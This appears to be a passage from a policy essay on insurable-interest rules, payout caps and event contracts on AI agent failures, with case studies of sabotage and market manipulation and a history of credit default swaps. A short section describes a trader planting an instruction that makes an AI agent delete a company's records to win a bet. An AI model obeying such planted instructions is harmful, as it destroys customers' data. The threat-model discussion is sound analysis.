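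James Davey, one of the three specialists, doubts that the rule deters murder at all, and points to homicide statistics showing that people kill their spouses for life insurance money. This is good evidence against relying on a formal relationship, because British law presumes that spouses have an interest in each other's lives without requiring proof of loss. A spouse may therefore meet the legal test and still welcome the other's death. The statistics are weaker evidence against a rule that caps the payout at the measured loss.

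Arnold-Dwyer and colleagues also give the best argument for excluding people without a stake. Each additional policyholder without an interest could benefit from the loss without suffering from it, and it takes only one of them to cause it. If 10,000 traders held contracts on a deletion and each had a one-in-100,000 chance of trying to cause it, the chance that at least one would try is nearly 10%. A stake requirement would shrink that group even if it didn't stop everyone who remained. How much this matters depends on how many traders could reach the agent.

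### Why full cover weakens care

Most deletions happen without sabotage. If a customer's protection pays exactly what the customer would lose, the customer gains nothing from a deletion but also has no financial reason to prevent one. The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Steven Shavell, whose work Molk draws on, developed the theory behind this.

Suppose an agent has a one-in-ten chance of destroying $1 million of a customer's data this year. For $20,000, the customer can keep a backup that the agent cannot reach, which cuts the chance of losing the data to one in fifty and the expected loss from $100,000 to $20,000. An uninsured customer would be wise to buy the backup, but if the customer is fully insured, it would pay the $20,000 while its insurer got the $80,000 saving.

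The insurer can leave part of the loss with the customer by setting a deductible. If the customer has to pay the first $200,000, the backup saves it 8% of that, or $16,000, which is still less than the backup costs. The deductible would have to exceed $250,000 before the customer had a financial reason to buy the backup, and the customer would then carry a quarter of the risk it wanted to insure.

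If the insurer can check whether a customer has the backup, it does not need a large deductible. It could cover the full loss and charge up to $80,000 less to customers with the backup, much as home insurers give discounts for smoke alarms. But an insurer that cannot see what its customers do has to choose between offering generous cover and giving them a reason to be careful.

Molk identifies four conditions that make carelessness worse: the policyholder aims to make money, the insurance covers most of the loss, money is a good substitute for what is lost, and the policyholder can affect whether the loss happens. Businesses that run AI agents often meet all four. A family may dread a fire even if its house is fully insured, but a company that loses a week's sales mostly wants the money. The company can also affect the risk of a loss, because it decides what the agent can access. In theory,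 then, carelessness is a greater concern with commercial AI cover than with home insurance. Managers may still be careful for other reasons, such as protecting their reputations and jobs.

A stake helps with care because it usually comes with access to the property. Franziska Arnold-Dwyer reviewed more than 50 property insurance policies and found many terms that only someone with such access could follow. For example, the customer can install a backup, which a stranger who has bet on the deletion has no way to do. But the same access also makes sabotage easy. A stake requirement tends to limit protection to the people best able both to prevent the loss and to cause it, which is another reason to cap what they can collect.

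### When the developer's loss is smaller than the harm

A developer may have too little reason to take care even without insurance. Suppose its contract caps what it owes the customer at $50,000. The developer could spend $10,000 a year to require confirmation before the agent deletes anything, which would cut the chance of a $1 million deletion from one in ten to one in fifty. The customer's expected loss would fall by $80,000, but the developer's would fall by only $4,000, so it would not add the confirmation step.

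Lost sales could make the step pay for itself if they raised the developer's total cost from a deletion to at least $125,000. For the largest disasters, even lost sales do not give the developer a large enough stake, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. A developer worth $10 million has at most $10 million at stake in an accident that causes $1 billion of damage.

A stake requirement compares the payout only with the holder's own loss, not with other people's losses. In this example, it would keep the developer from profiting by deleting the records, but it would do nothing to make the developer add the confirmation step. To achieve that, the law would have to require the step directly or make the developer pay for more of the harm.

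### Does the rule encourage what it forbids?

Loshin argues that the insurable interest doctrine can increase the danger it is meant to reduce. An insurer can wait for a claim before it challenges a doubtful interest, and if it wins, it has to refund the premiums at most. A policy that might be invalid therefore costs the insurer less than one that is certainly valid.

Loshin gives the example of a policy that pays $100 if an event with a 20% chance happens. The insurer's expected cost is $20, but it falls to $10 if there is a 50% chance that a court would void the policy. The insurer may then sell cover that it would otherwise have refused as too risky. Loshin calls selling such a policy and contesting it later "the insurable interest two-step".

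This works only when the law is unclear. A court may hold the insurer liable for bad faith if the buyer plainly has no interest, and the insurer has to pay if the buyer plainly has one. Loshin thinks unclear cases are common because an interest is a matter of degree. Competition might force insurers to pass the saving on through lower premiums, but Loshin argues that the rule would still give them no reason to turn risky buyers away.

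The same uncertainty should discourage a saboteur. In the example with one million contracts, a 50% chance that a court would void the payout reduces the expected payout from $700,000 to $350,000, which turns the trader's $300,000 gain into an expected loss of $50,000. Loshin's argument is therefore strongest for buyers who do not know about the rule. Many buyers may not, but someone who plans a crime around a payout is more likely to have checked whether the contract is valid.

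Some evidence supports Loshin's view that insurers are more careful when they know they will have to pay. Eighteen American states have "valued policy" laws, which can require an insurer to pay the full amount of a policy after a fire destroys a house, even if the house was worth less. Molk examined more than four million home insurance claims from 2002 to 2011 and found that in states with these laws, a claim was about 12% to 13% less likely to be for a fire. The usual theory predicts more fires in those states, because owners can collect more than their houses were worth. After a court unexpectedly cut back Louisiana's law in 2008, fires made up a larger share of claims there.

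Molk suspects that insurers in these states sell less excess cover because they know they cannot reduce the payout later, but had no data on policy limits to confirm this. The homeowners all had a stake in their houses, so the study tests the cap, not the stake requirement. The result also depends on the insurer being able to value the house before selling the policy, and nobody makes a similar valuation for a trader who buys event contracts.

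Loshin considers three fixes. Courts could define an interest more clearly, but a clear rule would probably exclude people with real losses. They could make insurers liable for selling invalid policies, but insurers could argue that the law was uncertain. Or they could order the insurer to pay someone else, as Texas does when it lets a dead person's estate claim the money from an invalid life policy. Loshin finds this option the most promising because the insurer must pay either way, but objects that it would take money from innocent policyholders. In the AI equivalent, a trader with no stake would have to hand over any winnings to the customer whose records the agent deleted.

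Loshin would rather abolish the rule and let insurers refuse dangerous policies or charge more for them. Insurers have shown little enthusiasm for this. When the Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart consulted on the rule in 2008, supporters said it protected insurers from invalid claims, which is close to Loshin's complaint about it.

The best reply to Loshin is to test for a stake before the sale. Arnold-Dwyer and colleagues describe a proposal that would require an insurer to refuse a policy if it knew, or ought to have known, that the buyer had no insurable interest. If the insurer sold the policy anyway, a buyer who could have obtained a valid policy of another kind could sue for the resulting loss. Insurers could then no longer profit by failing to ask about the buyer's interest. In doubtful cases, an insurer could still argue that it could not have known how a court would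 rule.

A regulator can avoid that argument by judging the product instead of each buyer. Posner and Weyl would have a government agency approve new financial products only if people were likely to use them more for insurance than gambling, and Macey and Enriques would apply their test before an exchange lists a contract. Under either approach, sellers and buyers would know before trading whether a contract was allowed. But a ban on contracts about deleted data would also exclude customers who wanted to hedge a real loss.

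Checking for a stake in advance matters even more on an exchange than in insurance. An insurer knows its customer and loses money if that customer causes a claim, so it has some reason to look for warning signs. On an exchange, the seller usually doesn't know the buyer's identity, and the exchange earns its fees whoever wins. Abolishing the stake requirement, as Loshin suggests, would leave nobody on an exchange with both the knowledge and the incentive to turn away a suspicious buyer. Testing for a stake only after the event would give losing traders a reason to challenge every winner.

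## Cases where people caused the event they were paid on

In theory, sabotage is worth attempting when the payout exceeds the culprit's own loss, the cost of the act and the expected penalty combined. Court and regulatory records give some actual figures for these amounts and show whether the culprits had a stake.

### Two attackers without a stake

On 11 April 2017, an electrician named Sergej Wenergold set off three bombs beside the team bus of Borussia Dortmund, the only German football club listed on the stock exchange. The blasts broke a player's wrist and damaged a police officer's hearing. Wenergold had bought put options, which gain value when a share price falls, and hoped the attack would bring down the club's shares.

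Reports differ on how much the Dortmund team-bus bomber spent on options that would gain value if the club's shares fell. The Local's *Dortmund team-bus bomber given 14-year jail sentence* (2018) gives about €26,000, while Reuters' *Borussia Dortmund bus bomber gets 14-year prison sentence* gives €44,000. He took out a loan to pay for them. Prosecutors estimated that he could have made up to €500,000 if the shares had fallen by one euro, according to DW's *Dortmund bus bomb suspect wanted 'to get rich'* (2017). The shares dipped by about 2% the morning after the bombing and had more than recovered by the close. AFP's *German-Russian man admits to Dortmund team bus bombing* (2018) gives his profit as €5,900, but Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Get-Rich-Quick Scheme That Almost Killed a German Soccer Team* says he sold most of the options at a loss. The court found him guilty of 28 counts of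 attempted murder and sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

Wenergold had left letters at the scene in the name of Islamic State, and many people believed them at first, but investigators found him through his trades. Bloomberg Businessweek recounts that a stock trader in Austria noticed that someone had bought 60,000 put options on the club on the day of the attack, and emailed the club's lawyer. The purchase stood out because few people traded these shares. Investigators traced one order to an internet connection at the team's own hotel, and police arrested Wenergold ten days after the bombing. His computer also held searches for the shares of cable-car companies, and he admitted in court that he had wondered whether to try again.

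Contracts on a single developer's agent would probably trade thinly too, so a large purchase just before a deletion should be easy to spot, though this helps only if the exchange knows who the buyer is.

A rule that required only some stake would not have stopped Wenergold, who could have bought one share in the club. Capping his payout by limiting his options to the shares he owned would have worked much better, because he would have lost about as much on the shares when the price fell as he gained on the options.

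The second attacker, Mark Barnett of Florida, built at least ten bombs disguised as groceries and offered a man $10,000 to plant them in stores of the retailer Target along the American east coast. The man was an informant and gave the bombs to the authorities before any exploded. A judge sentenced Barnett to 40 years in prison. Associated Press (2018) reported that he had bought options on Target's stock, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Convicted Sex Offender Sentenced to 40 Years for Plot to Bomb Target* describes a different plan, which was to buy the shares cheaply after the explosions and wait for them to recover. No stake requirement could prevent that, because someone who buys shares after a disaster doesn't hold a contract that pays out when one happens.

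### Killings and fires for insurance money

People who burn down buildings for the insurance usually own them, and people who kill for a life insurance payout are often close relatives of the victim. In 1955, Jack Gilbert Graham hid a bomb in his mother's suitcase, then bought insurance on her life at the airport shortly before her flight left. The bomb killed all 44 people on the plane. A test based on family ties would have let Graham buy the policy. British law applies such a test to spouses, presuming that they have an interest in each other's lives.

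Some killers have had no valid interest in the life they insured. In the case behind *Liberty National v Weldon* (1957), an Alabama nurse insured the life of her two-year-old niece by marriage with three companies, then poisoned the child. The insurers had sold her the policies even though the law already forbade them, and Alabama's highest court held the companies liable to the child's father. Arnold-Dwyer and colleagues' proposal is meant to prevent this failure by making insurers check for an interest before they sell a policy.

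If most people who killed for insurance money had a valid interest in the victim's life, that would show that the rule misses most of these crimes, but not that it is useless. Nearly everyone who holds a life policy has such an interest, partly because the law requires one.

Suppose that 999,000 of a million policyholders have a valid interest and 1,000 do not, and that 95 of the first group and 5 of the second commit murder for the money. Then 95% of the killers had an interest, but the murder rate is about one in 10,500 among policyholders with an interest and one in 200 among those without, roughly fifty times higher. Removing the interest requirement could be very dangerous in this case. Any real figure for the share of killers with an interest would likewise have to be compared with the share of all policyholders who have one. It would also have to allow for killers who lied about their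 relationship to the victim.

An arsonist who owns the building has a stake in it by definition, so the safeguard has to be the cap on the payout.

### A pitcher, a politician and a chief executive

Insurance criminals and bombers have to destroy something. Some people can decide the outcome of a bet simply by doing their job slightly differently.

On 7 December 2026, a jury in Brooklyn convicted the baseball pitcher Emmanuel Clase of rigging pitches so that gamblers could profit (ABC News, *Cleveland Guardians pitcher Emmanuel Clase found guilty of rigging pitches*, 2026). Online bookmakers take bets on the speed and type of a single pitch. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Current Major League Baseball Players Charged in Sports Betting* (2025), Clase began agreeing with gamblers on particular pitches in about May 2023. He threw many of them into the dirt so that umpires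 would call them balls. The gamblers won at least $400,000.

Prosecutors also accused Clase's teammate Luis Ortiz of throwing two prearranged pitches in June 2025. They said the gamblers agreed to pay each man $5,000 for the first pitch and $7,000 for the second, and won at least $60,000. The jury convicted Ortiz of a money laundering conspiracy but acquitted him of three other conspiracy charges, according to Associated Press' *Guardians pitchers Clase, Ortiz convicted in gambling conspiracy* (2026). The bribes are therefore weaker evidence of what it costs to corrupt a pitcher than the indictment suggested.

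Clase had a small stake in throwing strikes, because throwing a ball instead makes a pitcher's task a little harder. The gamblers had no such stake, so a stake requirement would have excluded them, along with almost everyone else who bets on baseball. Soon after the charges, Major League Baseball's betting partners adopted a narrower remedy. They capped bets on individual pitches at $200, which makes it much harder to recover the cost of a bribe of several thousand dollars.

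George Santos, a former US congressman, traded a Kalshi contract on whether he would attend the president's State of the Union address on 24 February 2026. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026) describes his trades and posts. He began buying "yes" contracts on 12 February. On 22 February he asked his followers on X what sort of suit he should wear to the speech, and sold all his contracts after the price jumped. The next day he complained that his journey had become a nightmare, which pushed the price down, then posted a video insisting he would be there, which pushed it back up. About 40 minutes after the video, he started buying "no" contracts. On the day of the speech he posted that he was watching it from an airport, and sold them at a profit.

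The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) settled its case against George Santos on 31 July, in its first enforcement action for manipulation of a prediction market. Santos had to repay $17,569.98 and pay a $17,500 fine, and the commission barred him from trading for three years, according to NOTUS's *George Santos Settles Kalshi Insider Trading Case With the CFTC*. Kalshi banned him for life and imposed its own penalty of $71,356, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kalshi bans George Santos for life over State of the Union*.

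Santos had complete control over whether he attended, so he could cause either outcome with almost no effort or expense. If he cared only about money, the CFTC's fine would have deterred him only if he thought he had at least an even chance of getting caught. With Kalshi's penalty added, a chance of about 17% would have been enough. The trading bans and the publicity would lower that threshold further.

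Santos also did not have to wait for the contract to settle, because he profited from price swings that his own statements caused, first in one direction and then in the other. Someone at an AI company could do the same by hinting at a serious failure and then denying it, even if the agent deleted nothing. A stake requirement would make this harder, because a person who loses from an event has no reason to hold contracts that pay if it does not happen.

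According to Akin Gump, insider trading law would not have covered Santos because nobody can steal information about their own plans. Kalshi's stricter rulebook bars anyone with any influence over an event, however slight, from trading on it. The exchange had already fined two political candidates under this control test for trading on their own campaigns. One of them, who was running for governor of California, had to pay $2,246.36 and received a five-year suspension.

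In October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reading out a list of words, including "Bitcoin", "staking" and "Web3". Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket had been betting on whether someone would say these words during the call. Armstrong treated it as a joke. A control test for traders, like any rule about who may trade, would not have stopped him, because he could decide who won without holding a contract. Macey and Enriques' proposal would have, because it keeps such contracts from being listed.

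### A weather station in Paris

Someone can also change the measurement that decides the payout without affecting the event itself. On 6 and 15 April 2026, the thermometer at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport recorded sudden rises in temperature during the evening. Traders on Polymarket had bet on the day's highest temperature in Paris, and one anonymous user won $21,398 on 15 April, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Betting on each of the two days was more than double the normal volume for Paris temperatures that month, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

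France's weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police. DL News reported that the complaint was based on physical findings on one of the service's instruments and on the sensor's data. After local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause, the trader deleted their Polymarket account. Online forum users suggested that someone had warmed the sensor with a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. The authorities were still investigating when NPR (2026) covered the story on 23 April. The evidence for tampering is strong, but those early reports did not establish who did it or whether the winning trader was involved.

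In Dortmund, Wenergold spent months planning and borrowed money to attack a bus, and his trades led the police to him. If the suspicion about Paris is correct, someone there heated a small instrument and earned about as much as Santos did, and the only visible trader was an anonymous account.

An AI incident contract would need a settlement source too. If it paid whenever a public database listed a deletion, a trader could submit a false report instead of attacking the agent. This would be easier and would harm no customer directly, but it would corrupt the record people use to learn about real failures. People tried something similar with a news report when they threatened the journalist Emanuel Fabian and offered him bribes over an Iranian missile strike.

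### How a staged AI incident would look

If a trader used a planted instruction to make an agent delete a company's records, the company's engineers might find the instruction, provided they kept a copy of everything the agent read. But they could easily mistake it for the work of a vandal or a blackmailer. To recognise the fraud, someone would have to compare the developer's logs of the agent with the exchange's records of who bought contracts beforehand, and the developer and the exchange normally have no reason to share these with each other.

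Incident databases alone will not fill this gap. The OECD's entry on the PocketOS deletion, for instance, classifies the event by the harm it caused, and such an entry can be accurate but omit a motive that nobody looked for.

People's past attempts to cause AI incidents for profit also provide little evidence so far. Some markets on AI disasters, such as Manifold's, use play money, so sabotage would win nothing worth having. A lack of sabotage in those markets therefore would not show that a real-money market would be safe. Better evidence for now comes from how people have behaved in other markets where they could easily cause the event.

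### How much money was enough

The table lists what each culprit or suspect made or stood to gain. "Control" here means that a person's position let them decide or change the outcome without first doing anything illegal to get that power.

| Person | Money | Stake against the event | Control through position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenergold | Hoped for up to about €500,000 | None | No |
| Clase's gamblers | Won at least $400,000 | None | No, but they had an agreement with Clase |
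| Clase | Bribes and kickbacks at times | Slight | Yes |
| Santos | Made about $17,570 | None apparent | Yes |
| Suspected tamperer in Paris | One trader won $21,398 | None apparent | Unknown |

Santos's profit was below the earlier example's $25,000 position limit. A limit that makes sabotage unprofitable for an outsider who must spend $100,000 to cause the event is much too high for someone who can cause it for nothing. The $200 cap on pitch bets is closer to what is needed when one person controls the outcome.

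Case records show that people do cause events they are paid on, and they give an upper bound on how much money it takes to tempt some of them. They don't show how often this happens, because they leave out anyone who succeeded without arousing suspicion. Even known culprits may have done far more than investigators first find. Clase's original indictment cited nine games. By February 2026, Ortiz's lawyer had said in a filing that Clase was accused of throwing rigged pitches in 48 games over 26 months, according to Field Level Media's *Emmanuel Clase’s pitch-rigging more frequent than believed* (2026).

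Opportunities for manipulation are also growing. Macey and Enriques report that American exchanges listed about 220 event contracts in all of 2021 and more than 8,000 in May 2026 alone. The few known cases among so many contracts could mean that manipulation is rare, or that exchanges and regulators have only begun to look for it.

### Whether stake or control better predicts the conduct

Most of the people in the table had no stake, but this is only weak support for a stake requirement, because hardly anyone on an open market has a stake and the great majority of traders never interfere with anything. Suppose 10,000 people trade contracts on a deletion by an AI agent. Of these, 9,900 have no stake, and 20 work closely enough with the agent to cause a deletion. If five of the 20 cause one, and none of the five has a stake, then about one in 2,000 of the traders without a stake is a culprit,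 compared with one in four of those with control over the agent, so an exchange looking for suspects should start with the 20.

Anyone who causes an event must have some power over it, so this comparison is biased toward finding that control matters. It is more informative to compare people whose position gave them that power with people who had to acquire it. Clase and Santos, who had it through their positions, could act repeatedly with almost no effort, and modest sums were enough to motivate them. Wenergold and Barnett had to build bombs, and neither made the fortune he wanted. Creditors who arrange a default to collect on credit derivatives also rely on their position, as lenders with influence over the borrower.

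Almost every insurance policyholder has a stake, so the lack of one can explain few of the crimes in insurance. Access matters more there too, since a spouse shares a home with the victim and an owner has the keys to the building. The Alabama nurse had no insurable interest in her niece's life, but she was close enough to the family to give the child a drink.

The weather station case suggests a limit to any control test based on job titles. If someone warmed the sensor, they may have needed no position at all, only a way to reach it. Many AI agents are more like that sensor than like a pitcher, because they read emails, web pages and documents that strangers can write. An exchange can bar a developer's staff from trading on its agent, but it cannot list everyone who can email that agent. For those strangers, a cap on the payout is the more useful safeguard, and it has to be low because an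 email costs so little to send.

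## Credit default swaps and the attempt to bring the stake test back

Banks developed credit default swaps in the 1990s to pass on the risk that borrowers would not repay them. The swaps work much like insurance, except that the buyer needs no stake in the debt. After the 2008 financial crisis, legislators and academics tried to bring the stake requirement back, and the European Union did so for swaps on government debt.

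Suppose a bank has lent a company $10 million and agrees to pay a protection seller 3% of that amount, or $300,000, each year for five years. The seller keeps the premiums and has to pay the bank only if the company goes bankrupt or misses a payment. If investors then expect to recover only 40 cents of each dollar the company owes, the bank's loan is worth $4 million and the seller pays the other $6 million.

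*Credit Default Swaps and Insurance* (Juurikkala, 2011) describes two ways of settling the contract. The buyer can hand over the debt and receive its full face value, or keep the debt and receive the difference between its face value and its current value in cash. An auction may determine the current value. Either way, the payout matches the fall in the debt's value, so a bank that owns the debt recovers roughly what it lost, as it would from an insurer.

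A hedge fund that never lent the company anything can buy the same contract and collect the same $6 million. Holding the contract without the loan is called a naked position. According to Juurikkala, hedge funds accounted for 28% of protection buying by 2006.

### How swaps escaped the insurance rule

Banks generally may not sell insurance, so the market in credit default swaps depended on lawyers agreeing that the swaps were not insurance. In 1997 the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, commissioned an opinion from an English barrister, Robin Potts. Potts concluded that credit derivatives are not insurance, because the seller must pay even if the buyer has suffered no loss and was never at risk of one. Potts also advised adding a clause saying that the parties did not intend to make an insurance contract. An ISDA representative later said that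 without this opinion "there would have been no market at all".

Juurikkala thinks Potts confused what insurance is with what makes it valid. Life insurance pays without proof of loss and is still insurance. A policy bought by someone with no insurable interest is also still a policy, though a void one. Eighteenth-century "interest or no interest" policies support this view, since Parliament treated them as marine insurance and voided them. English courts also look at what a contract does, not what the parties call it. But no court had ruled on the question when Juurikkala wrote, and the market had relied for more than a decade on an opinion its own trade body paid for.

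McCall (2015) explains that state law in the United States once restrained people from betting on securities they did not own, including at "bucket shops", where customers gambled on share prices without buying any shares. Posner and Weyl recount that, before 2000, federal regulators also required anyone who wanted to list a new commodity derivative on an exchange to show that it served an economic purpose such as hedging. Congress then passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000, which kept most privately traded derivatives out of federal regulation and overrode the state gambling and bucket-shop laws that might have voided them.

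State insurance law remained a possible obstacle. New York's insurance department had said in 2000 that credit default swaps were not insurance. Eric Dinallo, who later headed the department, said this answer covered only naked swaps, because the department had received "a very carefully crafted question". In September 2008, New York announced that it would regulate swaps as insurance when the buyer owned the debt, which would have left buyers without a stake outside insurance law. In 2009, a group of state insurance legislators proposed closing that gap by banning naked swaps.

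Neither plan took effect. New York suspended its own to wait for Congress, which passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010. The act brought swaps under federal regulation, declared that they are not insurance, and barred states from regulating them as insurance. A state therefore cannot use its insurance law to impose a stake requirement on a contract that counts as a swap.

### What critics blamed on the missing stake

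According to Posner and Weyl, the total face value of privately traded derivatives rose from $95.2 trillion in 2000 to $592 trillion in 2008. The money at risk was far less than face value, since many contracts offset one another, but the growth was still enormous. Dinallo blamed the crisis partly on unregulated betting by people who did not own the assets they bet on, and compared it to the panic of 1907.

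The best-known failure, the insurance group AIG, had more to do with the sellers than the buyers. AIG had sold far more protection than it could pay out on, and the US government rescued it in September 2008. Requiring buyers to have a stake might have reduced the number of contracts, but it would not have made AIG hold enough money to honour the ones it sold.

During the Greek debt crisis of 2010, many people accused hedge funds of attacking vulnerable governments to profit from a default. Posner and Weyl wrote in 2012 that politically influential holders of naked swaps might obstruct a rescue, but they considered this fear speculative.

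### Lenders who prefer a bankruptcy

The same worry applies to lenders, who often vote on whether a company survives. Suppose the company that borrowed $10 million is in trouble and asks its lenders to accept 70 cents on the dollar. If they refuse, it goes bankrupt and they recover 40 cents. In the United States, a bankruptcy triggers a swap, but an agreement of this kind does not. The table shows what the bank ends up with, excluding the premiums it has already paid.

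| Protection the bank holds | Company repays in full | Bank accepts the rescue | Company goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $7 million | $4 million |
| $6 million | $10 million | $7 million | $7.6 million |
| $10 million | $10 million | $7 million | $10 million |
| $20 million | $10 million | $7 million | $16 million |

With $20 million of protection, the bank would rather see the company fail than repay. A stake requirement with a cap would prevent that. With $10 million, the bank is fully protected but can still vote, which makes it an "empty creditor". It has no reason to prefer bankruptcy to full repayment, but it will reject the rescue.

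The bank with $6 million of protection is the most awkward case for a stake requirement. It has insured only part of its loan and still loses $2.4 million in a bankruptcy compared with full repayment, so it would pass almost any test. Yet it gains $600,000 by turning down the rescue. Full repayment is no longer possible once the company is in trouble, so bankruptcy costs the bank only the $3 million difference between what it would get in the rescue and what it would recover in bankruptcy, while the contract pays it $3.6 million. A cap therefore removes the incentive to cause a loss only if it is based on what would otherwise have happened, which nobody knows when the bank buys the contract.

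*Credit Default Swaps and the Empty Creditor Problem* (Bolton and Oehmke, 2010) formally models such lenders. It finds that some protection can be useful, because a borrower that could pay but would rather bargain down its debt is less likely to try this with a lender who can afford to refuse. Lenders are therefore willing to lend more. But they also tend to buy too much protection, which leads to bankruptcies that a deal could have avoided.

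*Does the Tail Wag the Dog?* (Subrahmanyam, Tang and Wang, 2014) provides the main evidence that this happens, from 901 North American companies on which swaps began trading between 1997 and 2009. After trading began, a company's likelihood of bankruptcy rose from 0.14% to 0.47%, and its credit rating fell by about half a notch within two years. As the theory predicts, the effect was stronger where more of the swaps paid only on a bankruptcy or missed payment, and not on a renegotiation.

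Traders may start buying protection because they already expect trouble, which would produce the same pattern. To deal with this, Subrahmanyam and colleagues looked for reasons unrelated to the borrower that a bank might use swaps, such as the bank's own shortage of capital, and the result held. However, a bank short of capital may also treat struggling borrowers differently, so this method does not completely rule out other explanations. The companies also took on more debt and more lenders once swaps were available, and either change can make a company harder to rescue.

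Later studies disagree about how often empty creditors change the outcome. In *Distressed Debt Restructuring in the Presence of Credit Default Swaps*, Bedendo, Cathcart and El-Jahel (2016) examined 163 defaults by American companies between 2007 and 2011. Companies with swaps on their debt were no more likely than others to go bankrupt rather than reach a deal with their lenders. But where empty creditors were most likely, lenders recovered more from the deals, which suggests that companies paid extra to get their agreement. *Do Empty Creditors Matter?* covers almost the same years but reports that fewer bondholders accepted the deals they were offered when swaps existed.

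The type of lender may explain some of the disagreement. *Credit Default Swaps and Lender Incentives in Bank Debt Renegotiations* (Chakraborty, Chava and Ganduri, 2023) examines companies that had broken the terms of their bank loans, which lets the bank demand repayment. These companies were less likely to default after swaps became available. Banks want to lend again and have a reputation to protect, whereas a fund that bought bonds last month may never deal with the company again. However, *Identifying Empty Creditors with a Shock and Microdata*, which uses records of how much protection each bank held, reports that default risk fell when the empty creditor effect disappeared. Most of the other studies have data only on whether swaps existed on a company's debt, not on who owned them.

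### A default arranged for a payout

In 2018 the American housebuilder Hovnanian arranged to default even though it had the money to pay. GSO, an investment firm owned by Blackstone, had bought credit default swaps on Hovnanian's debt and offered the company new loans on cheap terms. In return, Hovnanian agreed to miss an interest payment of about $1 million on bonds that its own subsidiary held. No outside lender would lose that interest, but the missed payment would count as a default under the swaps.

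GSO still needed to make the payout large, since the bonds of a company that can pay its debts usually trade near their face value. The deal therefore included new long-term bonds with a low interest rate, which investors would value at far less than their face value. The swap auction could use the price of those bonds to set the payout, so GSO had arranged both the event that would trigger the payout and the way its size would be measured.

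*Orphan CDS, Manufactured Credit Events, Insufficient Deliverables* (2018) explains that the incentives of investors who hold swaps on a company's debt can affect the company, even though it is not a party to the swaps. Hovnanian got cheap credit and GSO would get the swap payout, so the protection sellers would pay for both. One of these sellers, the hedge fund Solus, sued. In April the CFTC warned that manufactured credit events might be market manipulation, which Greenwich Associates also notes. Hovnanian missed the interest payment on 1 May, but GSO and Solus settled at the end of the month. Hovnanian then paid the interest within the grace period, so the swaps never paid out.

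A rule requiring only some stake would not have stopped this scheme, because GSO was about to become one of Hovnanian's lenders. A payout cap based on GSO's actual loss would have stopped it, because Hovnanian's missed payment to its own subsidiary cost GSO nothing.

In 2019 ISDA published amendments that changed the definition of a default, so that a missed payment triggers a swap only if it results from, or leads to, a decline in the borrower's financial condition. ISDA also changed how swaps treat bonds issued well below face value. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule against manipulating swaps on securities, including swaps on a single company's debt. None of these changes requires anyone to check whether the buyer has a stake.

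### Europe's ban on naked protection

Since November 2012, the European Union's Regulation 236/2012 has required buyers of credit default swaps on EU governments' debt to have a stake, by prohibiting naked positions. It does not cover swaps on companies. Sellers need no stake, so a fund that owns no Italian bonds can sell protection on Italy but cannot buy it.

An investor who owns a government's bonds has an obvious stake. The regulation also accepts anyone with assets or liabilities whose value is correlated with that of the bonds, such as a company that owns factories in the country or a bank that lends to businesses there. This test is much closer to Mr Justice Lawrence's test of likely loss in *Lucena v Craufurd* than to Lord Eldon's test of legal right. Under the detailed rules, a buyer can prove the connection by showing a correlation of at least 70% over the previous twelve months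 or by giving good reasons to expect one.

Correlation shows whether two values move together, but not how much money the buyer would lose. The rules therefore also require the swap position to be proportionate to the risk it hedges. Europe has both a test for a stake and a rough cap on the position's size, although "proportionate" is easier to dispute than an insurer's assessment of fire damage.

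The ban has two exceptions. Dealers who constantly quote prices to buyers and sellers are exempt, because customers with a real stake might otherwise find nobody to trade with. A national regulator can also suspend the ban for up to twelve months, and renew the suspension, if the market in its government's debt is not working properly and the ban might raise borrowing costs. European legislators evidently thought that excluding speculators might hurt the governments they wanted to protect.

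The International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined the early results in its *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2013. It found that trading in the affected swaps seemed to be drying up, but saw little sign of harm to other markets. The IMF concluded that the evidence did not support a ban, and warned that hard-to-trade swaps are less useful as hedges, even for people still allowed to buy them.

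The ban's effect on borrowing costs is harder to measure. In the summer of 2012, a few months before the ban began, the European Central Bank promised to do whatever was needed to preserve the euro, and struggling governments' interest rates fell sharply. Any benefit from the ban would be small by comparison and hard to separate from the effect of that promise. The European ban shows that regulators can write a workable definition of a stake when the risk has a market price, but it provides little evidence that the rule prevented a default.

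### Testing the product before anyone buys it

Posner and Weyl want to revive the insurable interest doctrine mainly to prevent gambling. They consider sabotage a weak reason for the rule, because insurers already have their own reasons to prevent it. They object that a bet adds risk for both parties, whereas a hedge removes risk for at least one. They modelled their proposed agency for approving financial products on the US Food and Drug Administration, and would let existing products continue.

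The agency would first estimate how many people stand to lose from the event, and how much more they would pay for the new product than for the next best way of protecting themselves. It would then estimate how many people would buy it to gamble, avoid tax, get round regulations, or exploit naive investors. To predict the amount of gambling, Posner and Weyl suggest asking professional forecasters what the product is worth. The more their answers vary, the more betting the agency should expect.

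Posner and Weyl illustrate this with a proposed contract that would pay according to the growth of national economies. Two economists had calculated that such a contract could benefit Americans by about $400 each by insuring them against a recession. A third used the actual spread of professional forecasts and found that people would bet so heavily on their own opinions that the losses would come to thousands of dollars each. The agency might still consider other benefits, such as useful information for governments, and Posner and Weyl call this example a close case.

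They are harsher on credit default swaps. They see little value in swaps even as a hedge, because an investor who fears a default can sell the bond. They would have allowed covered swaps and banned naked ones.

The economist John Cochrane objects that a medicine regulator has a clear question and clinical trials to answer it, whereas the proposed agency would have neither. After 400 years of share trading, people still cannot agree on which trades are speculative, and he says that nobody has credibly measured the amount of speculation even in an existing product. He adds that new contracts usually begin as private deals between two companies, and others find new uses for them later. An agency is unlikely to foresee these uses, given that tax authorities can take ten years to notice how people are using a product to avoid tax.

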